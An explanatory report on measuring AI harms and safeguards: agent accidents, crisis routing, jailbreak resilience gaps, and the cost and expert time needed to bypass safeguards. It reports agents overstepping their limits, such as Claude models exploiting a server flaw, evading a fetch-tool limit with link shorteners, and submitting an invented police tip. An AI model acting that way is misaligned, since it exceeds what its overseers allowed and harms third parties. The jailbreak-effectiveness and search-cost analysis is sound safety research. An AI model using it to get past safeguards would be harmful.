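For Haiku and Operator, the table includes only tasks that the agent had completed five times without harm in their original wording. This check could miss some risky tasks, since one that goes wrong one time in ten would still pass all five runs 59 per cent of the time. But the rates in the table are far higher than one in ten, so the wording probably matters a great deal.

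Some of these unlucky wordings also cause harm with other agents. Jones, Zhang and colleagues took 117 that humans had verified on the two Claude models and gave each one, unchanged, to seven other agents, three times per agent. Depending on the agent, between 35 and 54 per cent caused harm at least once. A user who happens to use one of these wordings therefore faces a substantial risk with several products. Vague requests to clean something up, for example, led agents to delete too much. The researchers concluded that agents don't reliably take basic precautions, such as preserving data and limiting changes to what the task needs, when nobody has spelled them out.

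Rates are much lower in natural use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its completions.

An AI agent can bypass a restriction on its own initiative, without the user asking it to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The incidents happened in tests and internal work rather than customers' tasks, but the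 people who set the tasks had not asked for any of these actions.

The report also describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the killer.

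Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions will nearly always leave something out, and Jones, Zhang and colleagues consider a complete list infeasible for everyday computer tasks. A person doing the same job would probably have known not to send the police an invented sighting.

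The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than its cybersecurity incidents earlier in 2026, in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. It thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry one out. The false tip is closer to ordinary use because it needed only a web page, a form and a vague assignment.

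### What prevents accidents

A filter for harmful requests has nothing to detect in a request to set up an account or try out a web page. Blocking every request that mentions SSH would stop a lot of legitimate work. Checking the agent's output helps only a little more, because turning on password logins is a normal command that some administrators want. Measures against accidents therefore have to respond to the user's condition, or control what the agent does and limit the damage.

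#### Crisis routing

When a system detects signs of distress, crisis routing can show a helpline, pass the conversation to a more careful model or alert another person. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI also notifies parents about possible risks in their teenagers' use of ChatGPT.

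Mistaken alerts of this kind will be common, but each usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal. In a hypothetical example, a detector screens a million people, 1,500 of whom show signs of suicidal planning. If it catches 90 per cent of those 1,500 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it is tolerable, but notifying their families would be harder to justify.

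After OpenAI introduced rerouting, wider access to hotlines and a new model, it estimated that answers about suicide and self-harm fell short of its guidelines 65 per cent less often. The changes came at about the same time, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of rerouting. Training probably explains a good part of the improvement, since the new model alone scored 91 per cent on a set of difficult conversations, compared with 77 per cent for its predecessor. The figures also don't measure how many people called a helpline or were safer as a result.

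A detector also needs access to what the user said earlier, possibly in another chat. OpenAI's system writes short factual notes about serious risks and keeps them for a limited time for use in later conversations. OpenAI reports that in tests across several conversations, the notes increased safe responses by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't work out how many unsafe responses remain. In a separate test, users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the notes. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so an error could still carry over from one chat to the next.

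The system prompt is the simplest safeguard in chat, and it has some of the clearest evidence behind it. Adding claude.ai's system prompt raised Fable 5.1's pass rate in self-harm conversations from 60 to 94 per cent, with the same underlying model. Anthropic had earlier changed the system prompt to address most of a decline in how Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide. Other companies' products built on the same model do not automatically have this protection, and Anthropic encourages their developers to add comparable safeguards. A distressed person probably does not know what instructions an app's developer wrote.

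#### Confirmation steps

The most familiar safeguard for agents is to ask the user before an important action. Someone who saw the invented police tip on the screen would almost certainly have stopped the agent. In the SSH example, the result would depend on what the agent asked. A user asked for permission to edit the SSH settings will agree, because the task requires it. A warning that every account will accept password logins would reveal the misunderstanding, but an agent that has misread the task this way may not include that warning. People also stop reading questions that appear too often. These cases support asking for confirmation as a sensible precaution, but they don't show how often it works.

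A separate system can intervene when no user is watching. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It ends the task, alerts a human and blocks the action before it runs, which is a clear advantage over a monitor that may detect the damage only afterwards. However, the classifier checks for particular kinds of misconduct, and the false police tip might not have triggered it, since the assignment involved visiting live websites.

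#### Narrow permissions

An agent without internet access cannot send a form to the police, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic disclosed the false tip in October, it said it had switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. There is some direct evidence that isolation works. Anthropic searched the records of recent internal evaluations run in its isolated environments and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach unauthorised outside resources. It did find that staff had set up some environments wrongly and that models had used the gaps, though without compromising any outside system.

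The restriction has to cover every route to the action. Claude got around a limit in one tool by using link shorteners, because that route was still open. Some tasks also need the permission that makes the accident possible. An agent cannot change one account's SSH settings without some access to them, so the safest arrangement would be a tool that can alter only that account. Building such tools for every task is a lot of work, and a general-purpose agent is attractive largely because it doesn't need them.

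#### Reversible actions

Some mistakes will get through, and it helps if the user can undo them. If an agent moves files to a recycling bin instead of erasing them, the user can recover any it shouldn't have removed in a few minutes. A saved copy of the SSH settings would let the user restore the old protection. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and restoring the settings would not remove an intruder who had already got in. A message to another person is harder to take back. Anthropic could not recall the false tip, and the company took two months to find and report it.

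## How much worse does the same system do under attack?

Failure rates for ordinary use and for attacks usually come from different studies, with different systems, requests and judges, so the difference between the rates doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. For example, in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, testers sent 400 harmful requests in plain form and graded the responses with one classifier. The original HarmBench test applies 16 kinds of attack to its requests and uses another classifier. If a model fails more often in the original test, either the attacks or a stricter classifier could be the reason.

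A paired test avoids this problem. The tester sends a set of harmful requests to a system in plain form, turns the same requests into jailbreaks and sends those to the same system. The same judges then grade all the answers by the same rules. The resilience gap is the difference between the two rates of safe answers:

resilience gap = % safe answers to plain prompts − % safe answers under attack.

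If a system answers 95 of 100 plain requests safely and 80 of the 100 jailbreaks, its resilience gap is 15 percentage points. The gap measures how much a system's safety drops under attack, not how safe it is. A system that falls from 99 to 91 per cent safe answers has the same 8-point gap as one that falls from 60 to 52 per cent, but the second gives unsafe answers far more often.

### What MLCommons found

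In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They chose the models mainly by number of downloads. Three had at most about 31 billion parameters, and five were larger. The test used 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, and twelve known attacks. The results exclude one attack because of a problem with judging it.

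A group of AI models judged each answer on two scales, which measured whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gave information that would materially help someone carry it out. In most categories, an answer was judged unsafe if it got the top score on either scale. Applauding a crime without explaining how to commit it therefore counted as unsafe, as did giving detailed instructions with a warning attached.

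Unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 points.

The average gap of 7.57 points across the eight systems doesn't describe either the small or the large models well. On this test, known attacks did a lot of damage to the three smaller models, which had an average gap of about 21 points. Their gaps add up to about 63 points, while the gaps for all eight systems add up to about 61. The five larger models must therefore have had an average gap of about zero or slightly less, meaning that known attacks did them no damage on average.

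Maple and colleagues call the difference between small and large models preliminary because they tested so few models. One of the three small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had used it to help choose the most effective attack settings, and one attack used it to write prompts. They noticed the second problem only after running the test, and warn that the gap they measured for Qwen may be too large.

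The type of attack also made a large difference. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a fixed structure did so 32.8 per cent of the time. Encoding the text, altering it slightly or ordering the model to ignore its rules worked only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, barely more often than asking plainly. The overall gap averages these weak attacks with the strong ones, but an attacker has no reason to use the weak ones. For role-play and template attacks alone, the gap is about 25 percentage points.

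The gap can be much larger still. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, found that direct requests succeeded 33.8 per cent of the time and one published attack succeeded 86.0 per cent of the time, a difference of 52 percentage points. Success rates for individual models ranged from 2 to 96 per cent. Those models are now old, but the spread suggests no single gap applies to all AI systems.

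### The hazards that got worse

The table gives Maple and colleagues' results for seven of the eleven hazards.

| Hazard | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
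| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven hazards | 7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Violent crimes and weapons had the lowest rates of unsafe answers to plain requests and the largest increases under attack. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack has more refusals to undo where a system normally refuses most. Under attack, the rates for all eleven hazards were within eight points of each other, so a low rate of unsafe answers to plain requests about weapons did little to predict the rate under a jailbreak.

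The plain rate for violent crimes comes from only three unsafe answers out of 192. Three more would have doubled it but reduced the gap by less than two points. The choice of requests is a bigger worry, since 24 requests can't represent everything people might ask about violent crime.

MLCommons has not published hazard results for individual systems because it cannot yet give adequate margins of error, so it is unclear how much of the rise in answers about weapons came from the three small models. Their much larger overall gaps suggest that most of it did.

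### Systems that did better under attack

Three of the large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave unsafe answers less often under attack than to plain requests. A model may have misunderstood a disguised request and given an irrelevant reply, or recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused regardless of the content. The judge may also have missed harmful content in an encoded answer. Maple and colleagues' results can't show which of these happened.

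The explanation matters because a model that can't decode a request today may be replaced by one that can. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak is safer against known attacks, but it may turn away a novelist who wants help with a harmless role-play. Testers could check for this by putting harmless requests into the same disguises and counting the refusals. Maple and colleagues are considering a test that separates refusals triggered by the disguise from those triggered by the harmful request.

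The way the researchers chose the requests may also have narrowed the gaps. They tried about 12,000 on twelve systems and kept those that drew unsafe answers from at least two, so every request had a failure rate of at least 17 per cent in the screening. This excluded requests that all the systems refused, where an attack could have raised the failure rate most. Among the remaining requests, they preferred those that most systems had handled safely, and two people then picked short, direct ones that were easy to turn into jailbreaks.

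The plain prompts also came from a public collection, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them, which would have widened the gaps. It isn't clear which effect of the selection was stronger, and neither the plain rate nor the rate under attack is an estimate for harmful requests in general.

### When the judge is wrong

Maple and colleagues compared their AI judge with human labels on 859 answers. The judge passed 16.4 per cent of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe answers as harmful. To see what such errors do to a result, let u be the true share of unsafe answers, m the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The recorded rate is then

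u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f = f + u(1 − m − f).

If the judge's false-alarm rate, f, were 37.9 per cent, it would mark at least 37.9 per cent of answers as unsafe even for a system that never gave an unsafe one. The benchmark recorded rates of only 11 and 19 per cent, so the judge must have raised false alarms far less often there than in the comparison with human labels, perhaps because the 859 answers in that comparison included more difficult cases. This means that nobody can use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

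The effect on the gap depends on whether the judge has the same error rates in both halves of the test. If it does, the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). With m at 16.4 per cent and f at an assumed 5 per cent, a recorded gap of 7.57 points would mean a true gap of about 9.6 points.

Answers to jailbreaks are harder for both people and machines to judge than answers to plain requests, because they often come as stories, code or encoded text. Suppose that 10 per cent of the answers to each kind of request are unsafe and the judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the safe answers to plain requests and 10 per cent of the safe answers to jailbreaks, it will record unsafe rates of 11.8 and 19.0 per cent. The jailbreaks will appear to raise the unsafe rate by 7.2 points even though they had no effect.

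Judge error could therefore produce a gap as large as the overall one. It less plausibly explains the 21-point gap among small models, because the difference in false alarms between the two halves would have to be much larger.

The human labels are also uncertain. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict (a reliability score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each of the other answers had only one labeller. MLCommons plans a larger set of carefully checked labels and a new judge for the next version.

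### Plain requests are not accidents

The reviewers favoured requests with a clear harmful aim, so the baseline consists largely of plain harmful requests. The 11.08 per cent is therefore not the failure rate for ordinary users.

Williams and colleagues reported a self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 answers in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, while the MLCommons baseline for suicide and self-harm is equivalent to about 14,000 per 100,000. The systems and rules also differed, but the rates differ mainly because nearly all ordinary messages have nothing to do with self-harm.

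MLCommons also left out requests for specialised advice, such as medical, legal or financial advice. Its rules allow full answers to these if the system adds a disclaimer, and someone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. The omission is sensible for a test of attacks, but it removes a category in which an ordinary user could easily come to harm by trusting a bad answer.

The test also covers only one text message and one answer, with no earlier conversation, so it can't detect the gradual failures that affect distressed users in long chats, and it leaves out attackers who learn from each refusal. Kapoor and colleagues' adaptive search did far better against Llama-3.1-8B than their best fixed template, so a small resilience gap on fixed attacks is weak evidence of how a system would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

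However, Maple and colleagues expect a system with filters around its model to do better than the model alone. The results also can't show whether models have improved since the previous MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which found a gap of 19.8 points, because the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed.

### Two newer public measures

Two measures launched on 1 December 2026 include the closed commercial models that MLCommons left out. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports, among other things, how well safeguards hold when an attacker wants help with chemical or biological weapons. It gives the "chance of a break within one attempt", where a break is a successful attack. This is the same measure as ASR@1, used earlier. The table shows the newest models with results.

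| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are low rates for jailbreaks, some of which extend over several messages. But if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts at chemical misuse with Astra, and after 12 with Neon. This estimate is rough because requests vary in difficulty and attackers learn from refusals. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports Gray Swan's finding that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. He adds that Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

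Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests, which now offer $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the November contest, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These averages combine people of very different skill. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants listed in Gray Swan's contest statistics achieved a break.

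Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces the Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five tests, one of which applies common jailbreak techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, child abuse, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. The score is an average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score.

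Quite different systems can therefore get the same score. Suppose the score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones scores 89.3. A model that refuses 90 per cent and answers 88 per cent gets the same score, although it fails to refuse harmful requests ten times as often.

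Results also depend on how testers count blocked requests. One part of the index builds on FORTRESS, a test in which Scale AI pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one. When a developer's filter blocks a prompt before the model can reply, Scale Labs records no harm if the prompt was adversarial and no refusal if it was harmless. Under those rules, a filter that blocked every prompt would get a perfect result. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of the test, so it may count blocks differently.

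Three imaginary systems make it easier to see how the resilience gap, the chance of a break and the Safety Index differ.

| System | Resilience gap | Chance of a break in one attempt | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 points | 0% | Full marks for refusals, none for harmless requests |
| Answers everything | 0 points | 100% | No marks for refusals, full marks for harmless requests |
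| Refuses only plain harmful requests | 100 points | 100% | Loses marks only on harmful requests in disguise |

These numbers can't be converted into one another. Gray Swan's 2.9 per cent for Astra and MLCommons' 17.85 per cent for weapons come from different requests, attacks, judges and models, so they don't show that Astra is six times safer than the open models. Rankings within the Safety Index also need care, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models without safety classifiers. It does this because a motivated attacker could also run an open model without them. An open model may therefore rank lower partly because it was tested without a filter.

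All three measures record whether attacks succeed, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it costs to break a model reliably. For someone choosing between two models, the most useful comparison is of their results on the same test, along with the separate rates for harmful and harmless requests if the tester publishes them.

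## How much time and money does a bypass take?

A safeguard can do well against a list of known attacks and still be easy to break. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, gave unsafe answers less often in response to the MLCommons jailbreaks than to plain requests. But in *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used one jailbreak already circulating on social media to get harmful answers from the model in every domain they tested, with a 100 per cent success rate.

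Testers also measure how much effort it takes to make an attack work reliably, because a fixed list of prompts can't represent an attacker who changes a prompt when it fails. Laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes an expert with specified tools needs to open them.

A success rate alone doesn't measure how much effort a bypass takes. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds. If each attempt costs one cent and nobody is monitoring the account, a success costs about a dollar on average. If the developer bans accounts after a few blocked requests, the safeguard protects much better at the same success rate. None of this applies to accidental misuse.

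### The price of an automated search

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, estimates the effort of a bypass in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of four commercial models. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into ready-made attacks. A program randomly drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

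The attacks had to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber threats. In each of the five domains, the researchers first tried every combination on eight requests. They tested those that worked on at least half of them on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the full set in at least one domain.

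| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over about $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over about $14,200 | 0 |

The counts understate the effect of expertise, because the expert set was half the size of the random one. About 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal against Grok, compared with 77 per cent of the expert ones. For Gemini, the share rose from about 2 to 46 per cent. The red-teamer mostly left out techniques that rarely help. Random and expert attacks did best in the same domains, which suggests the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. A cheap random search can therefore show a developer where a system is weak, though it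 understates how easily a skilled person could break it.

According to the technical report, a jailbreak for Grok that works in at least one domain cost $58 on average, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

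Testing with plain requests would have shown little of these differences. Timm and colleagues also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and Sol one each, and Fable none. The researchers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Sol, although the two models had the same result on this test.

The automated judges probably made the counts too low. On 600 answers that people also labelled, the judges missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. If those rates held throughout, a combination that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and fall short of the threshold. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because the human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen attacks on earlier Claude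 and GPT models. The judges and reviewers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

### From attempts to dollars

FAR.AI got the $58 and $278 by dividing the money it had spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That is a simple average, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be reasonably sure that it works. An appendix to the report therefore estimates the cost for someone who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

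cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor.

Each attempt costs what the developer charges for the input and output text. To save money, the imagined attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. A combination that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of passing this screen, while one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance.

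Combinations that pass go on to a total of 103 attempts. This is the smallest sample that meets two conditions in a test against the 75 per cent threshold. A combination that works exactly 75 per cent of the time must have at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted as better than that, and one that works 85 per cent of the time must have at least an 80 per cent chance. If a share s of combinations passes the screen, the average number of attempts per combination is

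8 + s × (103 − 8).

The number of combinations tried depends on how common universal jailbreaks are. The redundancy factor corrects for successful combinations that are near-copies of each other. If ten of them all rely on one trick, they amount to one weakness, and an attacker who hasn't found that trick will search longer than if the ten relied on different tricks. FAR.AI measures how many techniques the successful combinations share and raises its cost estimate accordingly.

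In an invented example, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10 per cent of combinations pass the screen, one in 50 is universal, and near-copies double the number of combinations the attacker must try. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination and spends about 0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $175. Without the screen, every combination would need all 103 attempts, and the search would cost about $1,030.

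The table gives FAR.AI's estimates for the two weaker models.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
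| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

An attacker who tests carefully pays between a fifth and a tenth of what a careless one does for the same jailbreak of the same safeguards. The choice of estimation method can also change which domain looks weakest. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by simple division, at $24, but in the fuller estimate it costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

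The ranking of the models by price is much more stable than any single price, and deserves more confidence. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the threshold for a universal jailbreak and the other settings, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini. All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They cover payments to the model's developer, but not the work of building the toolkit or the trouble of replacing a banned account.

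### What zero successes can prove

A search that finds no universal jailbreaks can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If a share r of all combinations is universal, the chance that N random ones include none is (1 − r)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/N, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 random combinations without a success, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.3 per cent of all combinations are universal.

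At that rate, an attacker would try about 333 combinations on average to find one. If testing each combination cost $40, an invented figure, the search would cost about $13,300. FAR.AI uses this kind of reasoning to reach its bound of about $14,200.

The report interprets the bound as 95 per cent confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least this much, if a universal jailbreak exists. That is too strong, because the bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. Even if only 0.3 per cent of combinations are universal, about one attacker in four would find one within the first 100 tried. The bound also does not cover jailbreaks built in some other way.

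FAR.AI reports the same figure, $14,200, wherever it found no universal jailbreak, including for Grok in biology. The figure therefore cannot show whether Fable is harder to break than Sol, or whether Grok's biological safeguards are as good as theirs.

### Attacks that adapt

FAR.AI's testers used only static attacks, which they prepared in advance and did not change in response to the model's answers. Some attacks included a follow-up message, but that was also fixed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says that leaving out adaptive attacks made the test easier than it could have been.

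The leaderboard used static attacks because an adaptive attack needs its own search against the live system, which is affordable for a few prompts but not for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that static attacks tend to stall against the best-defended systems, where adaptive ones can still make progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about its two top-scoring models.

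In February 2026, an automated method beat leading classifiers for a few hundred dollars. It used hundreds of thousands of queries, which triggered many flags. The cost would hardly deter a serious attacker, but the flags might, because a developer that reviews flagged accounts quickly could interrupt the search. Blocking only individual messages would let the search finish.

FAR.AI's static tests make more sense as a minimum requirement. The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which the group published with its results, says that no one should be able to reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks by using an attack readily assembled from known techniques. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use. A model that fails therefore lacks protection that was available to its developer, but one that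 passes may still be easy to break in some other way.

Developers could also train their models against these particular techniques without making them much safer overall. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and plans to revise the standard as methods change, which should help.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort by how long its own experts need to develop a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The testers tried to get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The later system required a new jailbreak, which took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

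The rise is encouraging, but two systems are not enough to establish a trend. The institute doesn't name them, so part of the rise may reflect differences between developers, which can be large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, says his team took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak the latest models from different developers.

Luck also affects how long a single search takes. If a system takes 20 hours to break on average, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, a team would break it within seven hours about 30 per cent of the time. Several teams working separately would give a much better estimate but cost several times as much.

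The recorded time excludes the years the experts spent learning how to do this. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a comparable attack. But a novice can also copy a jailbreak that someone else has published. The recorded hours apply to the first person who finds it, and until the developer fixes the problem, others may need only a few minutes to use it.

Davies says his team has responded to every advance in safeguards with more sophisticated attacks, so a safeguard that takes it seven hours to bypass today may be stronger than one that took seven hours a year earlier. He calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

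Hours and dollars are hard to compare, but at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's bound for Fable and Sol. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the two organisations tested different systems. But it shows why a bypass that is expensive to find by random search may still be cheap for a skilled person who learns from each refusal.

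### Bug bounties and contests

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders who report a way past its safeguards. UK AISI mentions such programmes as a way to find attacks that are spreading online, so that the developer can defend against them. A valid report proves that a bypass exists and, if the finder records their hours, shows how long that bypass took to find.

An unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret. It is strong evidence that a bypass is difficult if 200 skilled people each spent 30 hours trying, but almost no evidence if five people tried for an afternoon. The size of the prize alone doesn't show how much effort people made. Someone who thinks they have a 2 per cent chance of winning $20,000 can expect $400 on average, which may be worth a few hours of work but not several weeks. Some people will work for less because they enjoy it or want the recognition. A criminal or a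 hostile state may have reasons to spend far more than the prize.

The rules of a bounty also affect what it measures. If participants may keep their accounts after hundreds of blocked requests, the bounty tests the filters without the account bans that a real attacker would face. If it pays only for universal jailbreaks, participants have little reason to report a jailbreak that works on only a third of requests, even though that jailbreak could still be dangerous.

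Public contests are more informative when the organiser counts failures as well as successes, because readers can then calculate a success rate. Gray Swan's contest statistics list 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or one break for every 36 messages. The contest shows how a large crowd of volunteers performs against a group of anonymous models, but not how long a determined expert would need to break any one of them.

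Reported jailbreaks can also differ widely in severity. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale takes account of how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that is easy to deploy may still be hard to discover, since an expert may need weeks to find a prompt that anyone can then paste into a chat window.

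### Where the cheap routes are

The effort needed for a bypass can vary as much between domains as between developers. Davies describes one model that took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This explains some of the confusion in public reports about jailbreaks, because a developer can truthfully describe strong protection against biological misuse while someone else posts an offensive answer from the same model.

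A bypass takes no time or money when safeguards don't cover the request, and coverage can be uneven even within a domain. UK AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. In some cases the developer seems to have left a whole activity unrestricted. An evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 allow it to help develop cyber exploits, which take advantage of software flaws.

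A new model version may resist jailbreaks better in one domain but not in others. FAR.AI's expert combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included at least about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to the published summary of Davies's talk. Developers also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

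In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through DeepSeek's own paid service. The model refused every plain harmful request, but a public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time without changes. Struppek and colleagues put the effort at about 15 minutes. Two other attacks took them about 45 and 150 minutes and worked on 99.6 per cent of requests. Open weights were not the only problem, because the weakness was already public and DeepSeek could have added filters to its own service to block the attack.

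FAR.AI argues that everyone is only as safe as the available model with the weakest safeguards, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. This is true when all the models can help equally well, but strong safeguards on the most capable model still matter if less capable models can't do what the attacker needs.

### What makes a bypass more expensive

UK AISI found that models' capability, measured by a difficult science test, accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Researchers had once hoped that smarter models would recognise attacks and refuse. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands things that the weaker system monitoring it does not.

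This is compatible with large models' better results in the MLCommons test if capability helps against clumsy attacks but not well-chosen ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits that explanation.

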